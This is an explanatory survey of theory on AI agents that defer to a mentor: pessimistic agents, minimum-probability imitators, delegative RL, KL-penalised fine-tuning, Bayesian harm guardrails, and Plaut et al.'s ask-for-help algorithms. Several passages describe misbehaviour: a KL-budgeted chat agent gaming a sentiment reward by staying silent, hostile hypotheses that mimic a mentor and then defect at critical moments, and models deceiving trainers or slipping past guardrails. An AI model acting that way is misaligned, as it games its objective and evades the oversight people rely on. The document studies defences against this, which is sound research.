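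Cohen also replied that the agent won't try to cause the catastrophe, regardless of what the mentor would do. The paper proves that, with the same probability as in the main theorem, a policy that causes an unprecedented event has a pessimistic value of zero at the moment it does so. The agent therefore cannot expect to gain from causing the event itself.

This is a good answer to the commenter, but it is hard for the mentor to always act safely when the agent decides which situations the mentor faces. A mentor who has never caused an accident in normal conditions may cause one in a state that only the agent's choices could have produced. The zero condition makes this more likely, because the agent hands over control when it finds that every option could plausibly lead to disaster, and the mentor may have no experience of anything similar.

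## Bayesian learners that ask when likely hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that only tries to act as its mentor would. It therefore needs models of the mentor alone, whereas the pessimistic agent needs models of the whole world because it plans for reward. Like the pessimistic agent, the imitator gives posterior weights to its models, but it asks the mentor to act when the leading models disagree. The paper drops the assumption, made in earlier theory on imitation, that the world restarts.

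### Taking the lowest probability

At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the mentor by posterior weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, it queries the mentor, whose choice becomes the action.

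Suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and α is 0.05. The imitator keeps the second model because 0.07 is more than 5% of 0.97, the combined weight of the first two. It drops the third because 0.03 is less than 5% of 1, the combined weight of all three. With a smaller α, the imitator keeps more models and is more cautious.

With two kept models and two actions, the rule works like this:

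| Case | One model | Other model | Lowest probabilities | Chance of a query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near agreement | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Strong disagreement | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 |

If both models gave each of two actions a probability of 0.5, the imitator would choose at random and never ask. A program that abstained below 90% confidence would ask every time, even though the mentor could only choose at random too.

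The rule is cautious because, if the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability cannot exceed the mentor's own. The imitator therefore never chooses an action that the mentor would never choose. Queries can still make a rare action somewhat more common than it would be if the mentor always acted. In the case of strong disagreement, if the true model is the one that gives the second action a probability of 0.1, the imitator takes that action itself with probability 0.1. The mentor takes it after a query with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which brings the total to 0.18. If the chance of a query is *q*, the total is at most (1 + *q*) times the mentor's probability.

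### What the imitator's bounds are worth

The results assume that the mentor's real policy is on the list, with some prior weight *w*. The imitator then keeps that policy at every step with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, by the fair-bet argument from the pessimistic agent's safety proof. If *w* is 0.001, an α of 0.00001 gives a probability of at least 99%.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the queries. If θ_*t* is the chance of a query at step *t* and there are |A| actions, the expected sum of θ_*t*³ over all time is at most

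|A| (24/*w* + 12) / α³.

If the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite sum, queries must become rare, but they need not stop. If the chance of a query at step *t* were 1/√*t*, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and keep asking indefinitely.

Their toy example shows how far the formula can be from actual behaviour. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client leaves once the recommendations fit some other pattern 100 times better than the right one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried her about 487 times per run and no client left. Clients ask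 for a recommendation on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator queried her on about 4% of requests. The formula's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it gives no useful limit on the number of queries until the run is longer than that many steps.

The bound on bad events is similarly loose. As an event becomes less likely under the mentor, the limit on its probability under the imitator also goes to zero, but extremely slowly. With 100 steps, two actions, *w* = 0.5 and α = 0.005, the theorem limits only events that the mentor would cause with a probability below about 10^(−9,200). For so short a run, a cruder argument gives a tighter bound. Each step at most doubles the probability of any action, so 100 steps multiply the probability of an event by at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, as long as the imitator keeps the true model. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under the mentor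 would stay below about 10⁻⁹ under the imitator.

As with the pessimistic agent, an initial period in which the mentor makes every choice can raise *w*. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict one action and half on models that predict another, the true model's weight nearly doubles in one step, and 20 such steps could lift it from one in a million to near certainty. The increase depends on the wrong models making mistakes early. Cohen and colleagues also concede that they have no general way to estimate *w*, which a designer needs to choose α, and that no computer model will match a real mentor exactly.

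### Doing better than the mentor

An imitator can free up a mentor's time but does not aim to outperform the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that an agent can approach the best possible performance with help from a mentor who seldom acts optimally. In every state, the mentor (which Kosoy calls the advisor) must never take an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run, and must take an optimal action with a probability above some ε.

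The agent starts with a finite number of hypotheses, *N*, about a world with finitely many states. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each, it draws a hypothesis from the posterior, then follows a plan that is optimal under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates to the mentor, who chooses the action.

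Suppose the operator of the water plant uses the standard dose of a chemical 95% of the time and a better dose 5% of the time. The agent will not try the better dose while it has a hypothesis in which the operator never uses it. Seeing the operator use it once eliminates every such hypothesis. Since the operator takes only safe actions, the agent can then use the better dose every time.

The agent also discards any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold η. Without this step, it could keep delegating for too long because of unlikely hypotheses. But the agent may discard the true hypothesis. That hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/*N*, so the chance that its weight ever falls to η is at most η*N*. The designer has to balance this risk against the number of delegations.

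Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy and scales it to lie between 0 and 1. As the discount factor γ approaches 1 and the agent plans further ahead, regret shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 0.1 and 10 delegations, while a horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of 0.01 and 100 delegations.

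The constants matter a good deal because the regret bound includes a factor of *N*^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, four actions, a mentor who acts optimally at least 10% of the time, and recoverable errors that lose about ten steps' reward, the bound does not fall below 0.1 until the horizon exceeds three trillion steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The designer must also set the interval length and η in advance for one particular discount factor. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent could eventually query in every state if there are finitely many, whereas in the real world the same state never occurs twice.

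### Why staying close to an imitator may not be safe

Developers of language models often use a learned imitator as a safeguard. They first train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward while penalising the new policy for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy β, it is the average of ln(π/β) over the actions that π takes, in units called nats. If the base model shows a behaviour in 1 of 22,000 conversations, a policy that shows it in every conversation is about 10 nats away.

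This would be a strong safeguard if the base were the mentor's own policy, because any policy that does something the mentor never does would be infinitely far away. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the protection weakens when the base is a Bayesian imitation of the mentor. Suppose the imitator gives 99% of its weight to a model in which the mentor never presses a certain button and 1% to one in which the mentor always does. The imitator then presses the button with 1% probability, so a policy that always presses it is only ln 100 (about 4.6) nats away.

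Their main theorem generalises this to an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the mentor and halves a model's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. The proof adapts the altered worlds that made the pessimistic agent more careful in its safety proof. Here, each model of the mentor has an altered version that pursues near-maximal reward once some unprecedented event has happened. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the altered model keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original until the event. A policy that misbehaves in this way after the event is therefore at most about 0.69Δ nats from the imitator, however long it continues, which is about 69 nats for 100 extra bits.

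More training data barely helps. Once an event appears in the data, it is no longer unprecedented, but the length of the shortest description of an event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

To look for the effect in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat. The language model Mixtral served as the base policy and also wrote the student's lines. The reward was how positive a sentiment classifier judged the student's lines to be. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, instead of the usual penalty per token.

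With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student earned a neutral 0.5, and many empty exchanges fit into 256 tokens. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time.

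With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can make a 1-in-22,000 behaviour routine. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. This is evidence that an agent can push a predictor into a simple pattern and keep it there using few nats. The result doesn't support the theorem's more alarming claim about reward-maximising plans, because silence is a simple behaviour whether or not it earns reward.

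As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the minimum-probability imitator as the base. In the button example, the lowest probability of pressing is 0, so no finite budget allows it. If the kept models include the true one, any policy within a given distance of this cautious imitator is also within that distance of the mentor. Sometimes no policy is close enough, and then the agent has to ask. They could not test the remedy because nobody yet knew how to approximate the imitator efficiently.

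### Bounding the probability of harm

The same set of leading models can also be used to check someone else's agent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. The guardrail weighs models of the world by their posterior probability and uses the highest probability of harm that any leading model gives.

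Applied to the new treatment at the water plant, with illness among customers as the harm, the theories might give these figures:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of illness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new treatment works | 0.90 | 1% |
| It damages the filters | 0.07 | 20% |
| It poisons the water | 0.03 | 90% |

The weighted average is 5%, so a guardrail that compared the average with a 10% limit would allow the treatment. With α = 0.05, the leading theories are those in the first two rows, and the estimate is 20%. With α = 0.01, the estimate is 90%.

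If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm in any situation. This guarantee holds even if the data don't come from a fixed distribution. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.005, so the guardrail blocks the treatment.

Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that does not need the set of leading theories. It is the largest product of any theory's weight and its probability of harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. Here the bound is 0.027/0.005, or 540%, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%. They prove that, for independent data from a fixed distribution, the theory with the largest product eventually gives a high enough estimate, but they do not show how much data this takes.

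They tested guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions. The average reward of each action depended on a hidden string of ten bits, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened, and the agent often died. For intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious estimate when the average is easy to compute, although a game with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses is a poor test of how guardrails handle rare disasters.

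The agent often died when the guardrail allowed a 10% chance of harm per action, even if the guardrail used the true probabilities. Over 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. The limit on each action has to be much lower than the risk the operator would accept over the whole run.

Outside toy problems, all of these methods require approximating the posterior. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to sample plausible theories directly, and they cite work on causal structures and language models as a sign that this is feasible. But finding all the leading theories is much harder than sampling typical ones, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates. Cohen and colleagues consider the simpler option of using a group of separately trained models, but they hesitate to endorse it where catastrophe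 is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible kind of model.

### Hypotheses that wait

A hypothesis could predict the mentor perfectly for years and then recommend something disastrous at a critical moment. Training data cannot rule it out before it makes a mistake. Alignment researchers worry that a sufficiently powerful search for good predictors could find such a hypothesis, perhaps one that behaves this way because it contains a planning process with its own goals.

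The minimum-probability imitator is well defended against a single bad recommendation. As long as it keeps the true model, a hostile model can only lower the probability that the imitator assigns to an action, which leads to a query rather than a disaster. The drawback is extra queries, which were debated at length in the comments on michaelcohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the forum post that announced the imitation result.

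Paul Christiano described a hard case with *N* models and *N* decisions, where one model disagrees with all the others on each decision. Usually the dissenting model is hostile and the majority is right. On one decision, however, the dissenter is the true model and all the others recommend the same catastrophic action. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to query every time. The number of queries then grows in proportion to 1/*w*, and *w* would be minuscule for a realistic model of a human.

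michaelcohen agreed, and added that the bound in the paper is worse still. But he found the case far-fetched. Most wrong models would fail on the first paragraph of text they had to predict, so early data would eliminate them in large batches. What remains is the ratio between the weight of hostile models and the weight of the true one.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched an algorithm that depends on this ratio. Assume two possible actions, models that make definite predictions, a true model with a prior weight of at least δ, and hostile models with a total prior weight of at most ε. The learner adds up the prior weights of the models not yet ruled out that favor each action. If one action leads by more than ε, the hostile models cannot account for the lead, so the learner takes that action. It also acts if all the remaining models agree, and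 otherwise it queries. At first, each query eliminates about half the remaining weight. Once little more than ε is left, each query still eliminates at least one model of weight δ or more. The total number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, or about 20 with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001.

Christiano accepted this for mentors who act predictably and guessed that random behaviour would make the dependence on ε/δ quadratic. michaelcohen was less sure that the argument would carry over, since probabilities can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum. Christiano worried more that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that if a model of a person takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising for the honest version to be 100 bits longer than an effective hostile one.

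michaelcohen expected the reverse. A hostile model has to work out what the mentor would do and then also decide when to deviate, so the honest part alone should be shorter. Christiano answered that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a long one and run it, just as a short description of a world can contain a complicated person.

They also disagreed about when hostile models would act. michaelcohen thought that they would tend to choose the same few important moments, so one query could expose many of them. Christiano replied that a competent hostile model would avoid moments when the learner was likely to ask. He added that many systems might stop to ask at the same time, leaving their mentors unable to answer them all.

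Kosoy hoped to lower the ratio by designing a prior that gives no advantage to hypotheses in which the learner is inside a simulation run by hostile agents. She thought that most flaws in a prior would affect hostile and true hypotheses about equally. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any flaw left in the prior. Neither had an estimate of ε/δ for a real learning system, and the number of queries depends almost entirely on that ratio.

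In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) later argued that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They replied to six opposing arguments, including one that Christiano published in 2016 and the argument that a trained model might deceive its trainers until it can act freely.

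## Asking a mentor when no similar case has been seen

No one knows how many queries the Bayesian learners would need with a realistic prior, and their posteriors usually take too much computation to calculate. The computational problem remains in recent work. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a regret bound and a safety guarantee for a Bayesian agent that hands control to a trusted mentor, but it leaves computable approximations to future work.

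*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of distance instead of a posterior. Before the agent takes an action, it looks for a similar earlier case in which its mentor chose that action, and it asks the mentor if it finds none. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable error, which includes a car crash as well as a disaster for society.

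### The chance of getting through the whole run

At each step the agent observes an input, then either acts or queries the mentor, who shows the action for that input. The payoff is the chance that the step passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. For example, payoffs of 0.99, 0.98 and 1 give a chance of about 97%.

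The agent never sees these payoffs. A driver who gets home safely knows there was no crash, but not how likely one was. The agent learns only from its queries.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's own. If the mentor's chance is 99% and the agent's is 95%, the regret is 0.04. In the conference version of the work, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) subtract the natural logarithms of the two chances instead. That gives almost the same number here, 0.041, but is more informative for runs so long that even the mentor will probably fail. If the mentor's chance is one in a thousand and the agent's is one in a million, the plain difference is below 0.001, while the difference in logarithms is 6.9.

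Avoiding catastrophe requires a stronger guarantee than the usual one in learning theory, which is that the average regret per step goes to zero. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent adds a risk of catastrophe of 1/√*T* at each of *T* steps. The risk per step goes to zero as *T* grows. But over a million steps it is 0.001 per step, and the chance of surviving them all is 0.999^1,000,000, which is less than 10⁻⁴³⁴. Even an added risk of 1/*T* per step leads to catastrophe in about 63% of long runs. The added risk per step has to shrink faster than 1/*T*, so that the total goes to zero.

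The total risk over a run of a million steps can be lower than the total over a run of a thousand, because the agent is given the run length *T* in advance and sets its parameters more cautiously when *T* is larger. Within a single run, the accumulated risk only grows.

### Similar cases and smoothed inputs

To learn anything from earlier queries, the agent must be able to transfer what the mentor did in one case to another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call the assumption that makes this possible local generalization. Let π(*x*) be the mentor's action for input *x*, and μ(*x*, *y*) the payoff of action *y* there. For any two inputs *x* and *x*′, the assumption is that

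|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the inputs and *L* is a constant. Both payoffs are for the present input *x*. The assumption limits how much the agent can lose by doing what the mentor did at *x*′ instead of what the mentor would do now.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a later paper by Plaut and colleagues, gives the example of spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer, other things being equal. If *L* is 0.1 per millimetre, treating the smaller spot as the radiologist treated the larger one changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01. The assumption may fail if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm and size is the only thing recorded. Plaut and colleagues respond that the two spots are then not really similar, and that a better encoding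 would place them far apart.

The other assumption limits the adversary that supplies the inputs. In the smoothed setting, the adversary can choose only a probability distribution for each input, and no region may receive more than 1/σ times its share of the input space. With σ = 0.1, a region that makes up 1% of the space can receive at most 10% of the probability. If σ is 1, every input is uniformly random, and as σ approaches 0, the adversary approaches full control over the inputs. It may change the distribution at every step in response to what the agent has done.

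Smoothing the inputs rules out the attack on cut-offs in which the adversary keeps halving the range of possible values. After 50 halvings, the remaining range is 1/2⁵⁰ of the original. With σ = 0.1, the next input has a less than one in 100 trillion chance of falling in it. For this reason, a finite VC dimension is enough to make learning possible with smoothed inputs, whereas a full adversary generally requires a finite Littlestone dimension.

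### Why a safe mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization and a perfectly safe mentor, any algorithm whose query rate goes to zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1 if nothing limits the mentor's policy. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor was certain to avoid.

In the construction, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is split into 100,000 equal sections, and a coin flip for each section determines which action is perfectly safe there. The other action is safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises towards the middle as steeply as local generalization allows. With *L* = 1, the risk peaks at 1 in 200,000. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe action can change from one section to the next without a jump in risk. A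 query in one section therefore gives no information about which action is safe in any other.

Suppose the agent has a million steps and makes 10,000 queries. It makes no query in at least 90,000 sections, where it can only guess. It chooses the wrong action on more than 400,000 steps, at an average risk of 1 in 400,000 per step, so its chance of getting through the run is about one in three.

The agent is less likely to survive a longer run. If the number of queries grows like *T*^(2/3), it makes 100 million queries in a trillion steps. With 10 billion sections, its chance of survival is about four in a million.

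The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent could ask in every one. With a million sections for a million steps, each error would reduce the agent's chance of survival so little that it would survive with a probability of at least 61% even if it were always wrong. The proof, like both examples, uses the geometric mean of the number of queries and the number of steps. The result holds even if the agent knows *L* and sees all the inputs in advance.

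The adversary succeeds because the mentor's policy can combine actions across the sections in any pattern. The VC dimension of the set of possible policies equals the number of sections, which grows without limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension or, if the inputs are smoothed, finite VC dimension. Ordinary online learning, in which no error is fatal, is possible under the same conditions.

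Local generalization is also necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent must make no errors. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible without frequent queries, even when the inputs are smoothed and the class has finite VC dimension.

### The algorithm

The agent starts by replacing the policy class with a finite list of candidate policies, chosen so that at least one is a close match for any policy in the class. Each candidate starts with the same weight. At each step, the agent does the following:

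1. With probability *p*, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have chosen a different action.
2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. That candidate's choice is the proposed action.
3. It searches its record for earlier inputs on which the mentor chose the proposed action, and finds the nearest. If even that one is farther away than a threshold *r*, the agent queries the mentor and adds the input and the mentor's action to the record.
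4. If there is a recorded input within *r*, the agent takes the proposed action.

The standard Hedge method weights candidates by their past errors and follows one at random. Plaut and colleagues use a version that learns only from occasional queries.

The search in the third step covers only cases in which the mentor took the proposed action. Suppose a self-driving car has a record of the mentor braking in a nearly identical scene, but the chosen candidate proposes swerving. The record of braking doesn't justify swerving, so the car asks the mentor for help if the mentor has never swerved in similar conditions.

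The random queries give the agent a fair sample of all its proposals. Many of these queries concern familiar inputs, which lets the agent discover errors it would never find if it asked only about unfamiliar ones.

### Few errors, and cheap ones

In one dimension with a million steps, the algorithm's settings are *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Hedge makes about 100 errors, where an error is an action that differs from the mentor's. The distance check lets the agent act alone only if the mentor has chosen the same action at an input no more than 0.0001 away, so local generalization limits the loss from each error to 0.0001*L*. Together, the errors add at most 100 × 0.0001*L*, or 0.01*L*, to the chance of catastrophe.

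The agent needs both Hedge and the distance check. With Hedge alone, any of the 100 errors might be fatal. If the agent used only the distance check, each error would add little risk, but it might make a million of them. The bound on the total risk would then be 100*L*, which is useless as a limit on a probability unless *L* is very small.

The constants are significant. For a class of VC dimension 1, the formula for Hedge allows about 2,600 errors rather than 100, and approximating the class by a finite list can add more.

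The proof also has to show that the distance check does not trigger too many queries. Plaut and colleagues point out that these queries need not all lie at least *r* apart. If the agent proposes swerving and the mentor brakes, the record gains only a case of braking, so a proposal to swerve at the same spot would trigger another query. They therefore count separately the queries on which the proposal was wrong, which the analysis of Hedge already limits. Queries on which the proposal was right do lie at least *r* apart for each action, so only a limited number fit in the input space. In one dimension, about 10,000 fit in an interval of length 1.

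If *n* is the number of dimensions, *d* the VC or Littlestone dimension and *D* the greatest distance between any two inputs, the full bounds for two actions are of the order of

- regret: (*dL*/σ) · *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) · log *T*
- queries: *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) · ((*d*/σ) log *T* + *D*^*n*)

With a full adversary and a finite Littlestone dimension, the bounds don't depend on σ. When there are more than two actions, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm per action to predict whether the mentor would choose that action. This multiplies both bounds by the number of actions. The regret bound also holds for the sum of the payoffs, so total damage goes to zero too.

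A problem can be easier than it is in ordinary online learning when errors do little harm. With cut-offs on the number line, a full adversary can still force errors forever, but only by placing inputs closer and closer to the true cut-off, where local generalization makes the errors almost harmless.

Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for this case. It divides the line into short buckets, asks the mentor about the first input that falls in each bucket, and repeats the answer for later inputs there. When a bucket has received too many inputs, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again, because the bucket might contain the cut-off. With inputs between 0 and 1, a million steps and buckets that start at a length of 0.0001, it makes at most 50,000 queries and has regret of at most 0.04*L*, constants included. It is not yet known whether every class with a finite VC dimension is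 learnable against a full adversary in this model.

### What happens in rich environments

The bounds become much weaker as the number of dimensions grows. For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms and taking *L* = 1, they are:

| Dimensions | Distance threshold *r* | Regret | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 966,000 |

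In one dimension, the agent asks on a tenth of its steps and is nearly as safe as the mentor. In a hundred dimensions, it asks on about 97% of its steps, and the guarantee still allows it to be far less safe than the mentor. The guarantee is this weak because the threshold is 0.87 and inputs are assumed to be at most one unit apart, so nearly any earlier case counts as similar. A smaller threshold would require far more cases than the agent could collect in a million steps, because the number of small regions needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

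The agent asks for help on a smaller share of its steps as the run gets longer, but with many dimensions the run needed is impractically long. The agent asks on at most half its steps once the number of steps, *T*, reaches 2^(4*n*+2), where *n* is the number of dimensions. That is 64 steps in one dimension, about four trillion in ten, and about 10¹²¹ in a hundred.

In ten dimensions, doubling the greatest distance between inputs multiplies the term *D*^*n* by 1,024. A designer can avoid this increase by measuring distances in larger units, but *L* and the regret bound then grow in proportion.

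Here *n* is the number of dimensions in the encoding the agent uses to measure distance, so an agent that reduces each camera image to ten features has *n* = 10, however many pixels the image has. But an encoding with few features is more likely to omit the one that makes a case dangerous. Suppose a program compares chest X-rays only by the width of the heart relative to the chest. It will find many adult X-rays close to an infant's and will not ask the mentor. Adding the patient's age would separate them but increase *n* by one.

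### When actions change what comes next

The model so far compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, and the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward and whose actions affect its later states. Plaut and colleagues compare two separate runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the agent, so ending up in a worse part of the world counts fully against the agent. In the Heaven or Hell problem, their agent has an empty record at the first step, so it asks and follows the mentor.

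The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

Because the mentor's policy is in the class, an ordinary learner that sees the mentor's action after every step can limit its errors to *d*, the Littlestone dimension of the class. If the learner instead sees the mentor's action on only *k* randomly chosen steps out of *T*, queries catch about one in every *T*/*k* errors, so the expected number of errors is at most *dT*/*k*. With a million steps, about 32,000 queries and *d* = 1, this bound is about 32 errors. The earlier analysis of Hedge gave a bound that grows with the square of *T*/*k*, because it did not use the fact that one policy in the class is always right.

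**From few errors to no catastrophe.** Adding the distance check makes the agent ask whenever no recorded case with the proposed action is close enough. In one dimension with a million steps, the threshold is now 0.001, which limits the total added risk to about 32 × 0.001*L*, or 0.03*L*. This is three times the earlier bound on regret, but the agent makes only about a third as many queries. Any learner that makes few errors can replace Hedge.

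**From no catastrophe to high reward.** This reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. If *R* is the bound on the total added risk and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (*T* + 1)*R*. When *R* goes to zero, so does the shortfall per step.

Plaut and colleagues argue that an agent built only to avoid catastrophe also earns reward. They acknowledge that safety in one particular world does not ensure reward there, and an agent that does nothing might be perfectly safe and earn nothing. Their argument relies on a safety guarantee that holds much more generally. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The same run must therefore satisfy the bound for every definition of catastrophe that obeys local generalization, including definitions chosen after the run.

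One can then choose definitions that penalise the agent for reaching different states from the mentor. An agent that does nothing would fail this test if the mentor would have acted. An agent that passes under every such definition must reach nearly the same states as the mentor, with nearly the same probabilities.

The proof splits the lost reward into two parts. The first is the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches, which is at most *R*. The second is the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have. This is at most *TR* over *T* steps, because at each step the probabilities of the agent's and the mentor's states differ by at most about *R* and the reward is at most 1.

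In the final theorem, the bounds on lost reward and on queries both grow like *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)):

- lost reward: *L* · *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) · (*d* log *T* + 1/σ)
- queries: *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) · (*d* + 1/σ + the expected value of *D*^*n*)

As before, the terms with σ drop out for a class with a finite Littlestone dimension. Local generalization now requires that when the agent copies the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the possible next states change only slightly.

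With constants and logarithms left out, the bounds on queries and on lost reward over a million steps are both about 32,000 in one dimension, 534,000 in ten and 934,000 in a hundred. The most reward that could be lost is a million. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large. They also mention that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces in which every error is recoverable. This suggests that the bounds are large mostly because of the size of the space, and that irreversible errors add little once a mentor is available.

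### Do the assumptions hold?

The agent has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the mentor has to follow one fixed policy. Nobody has such a class for a human surgeon, who may also treat the same case differently on different days. If the class doesn't include the mentor's true policy, the distance check still limits how bad each error can be, but the agent could make any number of errors.

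A suitable class can also be too large to use. In one dimension with a million steps, the 2024 algorithm may need up to 410,000 candidate policies if the VC dimension is 1, and about 10⁵⁶ if it is 10. It must update all their weights after each random query. Plaut and colleagues say their later algorithm is not ready for practical use either, partly for this reason.

Smoothed inputs are a more natural assumption for a stream of X-rays than for an agent's own states. When an action leads to one state with certainty, all the probability falls on that state, and the assumption allows this for at most 1/σ different states. In a predictable world where the agent never sees the same state twice, the guarantee therefore holds only for classes with finite Littlestone dimension, a condition that excludes even simple cut-offs.

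The agent does not need to know *L* or how the encoding works, only how far the current input is from the nearest relevant case. But the theorem assumes that the agent measures this distance perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they call building such a detector a major open problem. They also assume that the agent observes its state completely. If a child is hidden behind a parked van, the scene may look identical to hundreds of harmless ones, so the car won't ask for help.

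*L* may also be large where safety matters most. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) finds that, in the control problems it analyses, the best controller can change more sharply from task to task if it has to meet a safety requirement. In one experiment with limited data, learners that imitated a safe teacher had an error of 2.6 on the tasks they had trained on and about 3,904 on new tasks. For learners that imitated an unsafe teacher, the errors were 2.3 and about 50. The result concerns changes of task, so it does not measure *L* directly. But if safe behaviour varies this sharply between similar cases, the regret bound grows in proportion to *L*. With *L* = 100, the figure of 0.01 for one dimension becomes 1, which guarantees nothing.

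The mentor has to be extremely safe, because the agent is only guaranteed to be almost as safe. For a mentor to have a 99% chance of completing a million steps safely, its risk per step must be about one in 100 million. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

The mentor must also be available at every step, since the agent can't predict when an unfamiliar input will arrive. Much of the burden on the mentor arises because the agent starts with an empty record. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it a set of the mentor's past decisions, which could greatly reduce the number of queries. A hospital with an archive of X-ray readings could easily provide such a set, but only for the kinds of patient in the archive.

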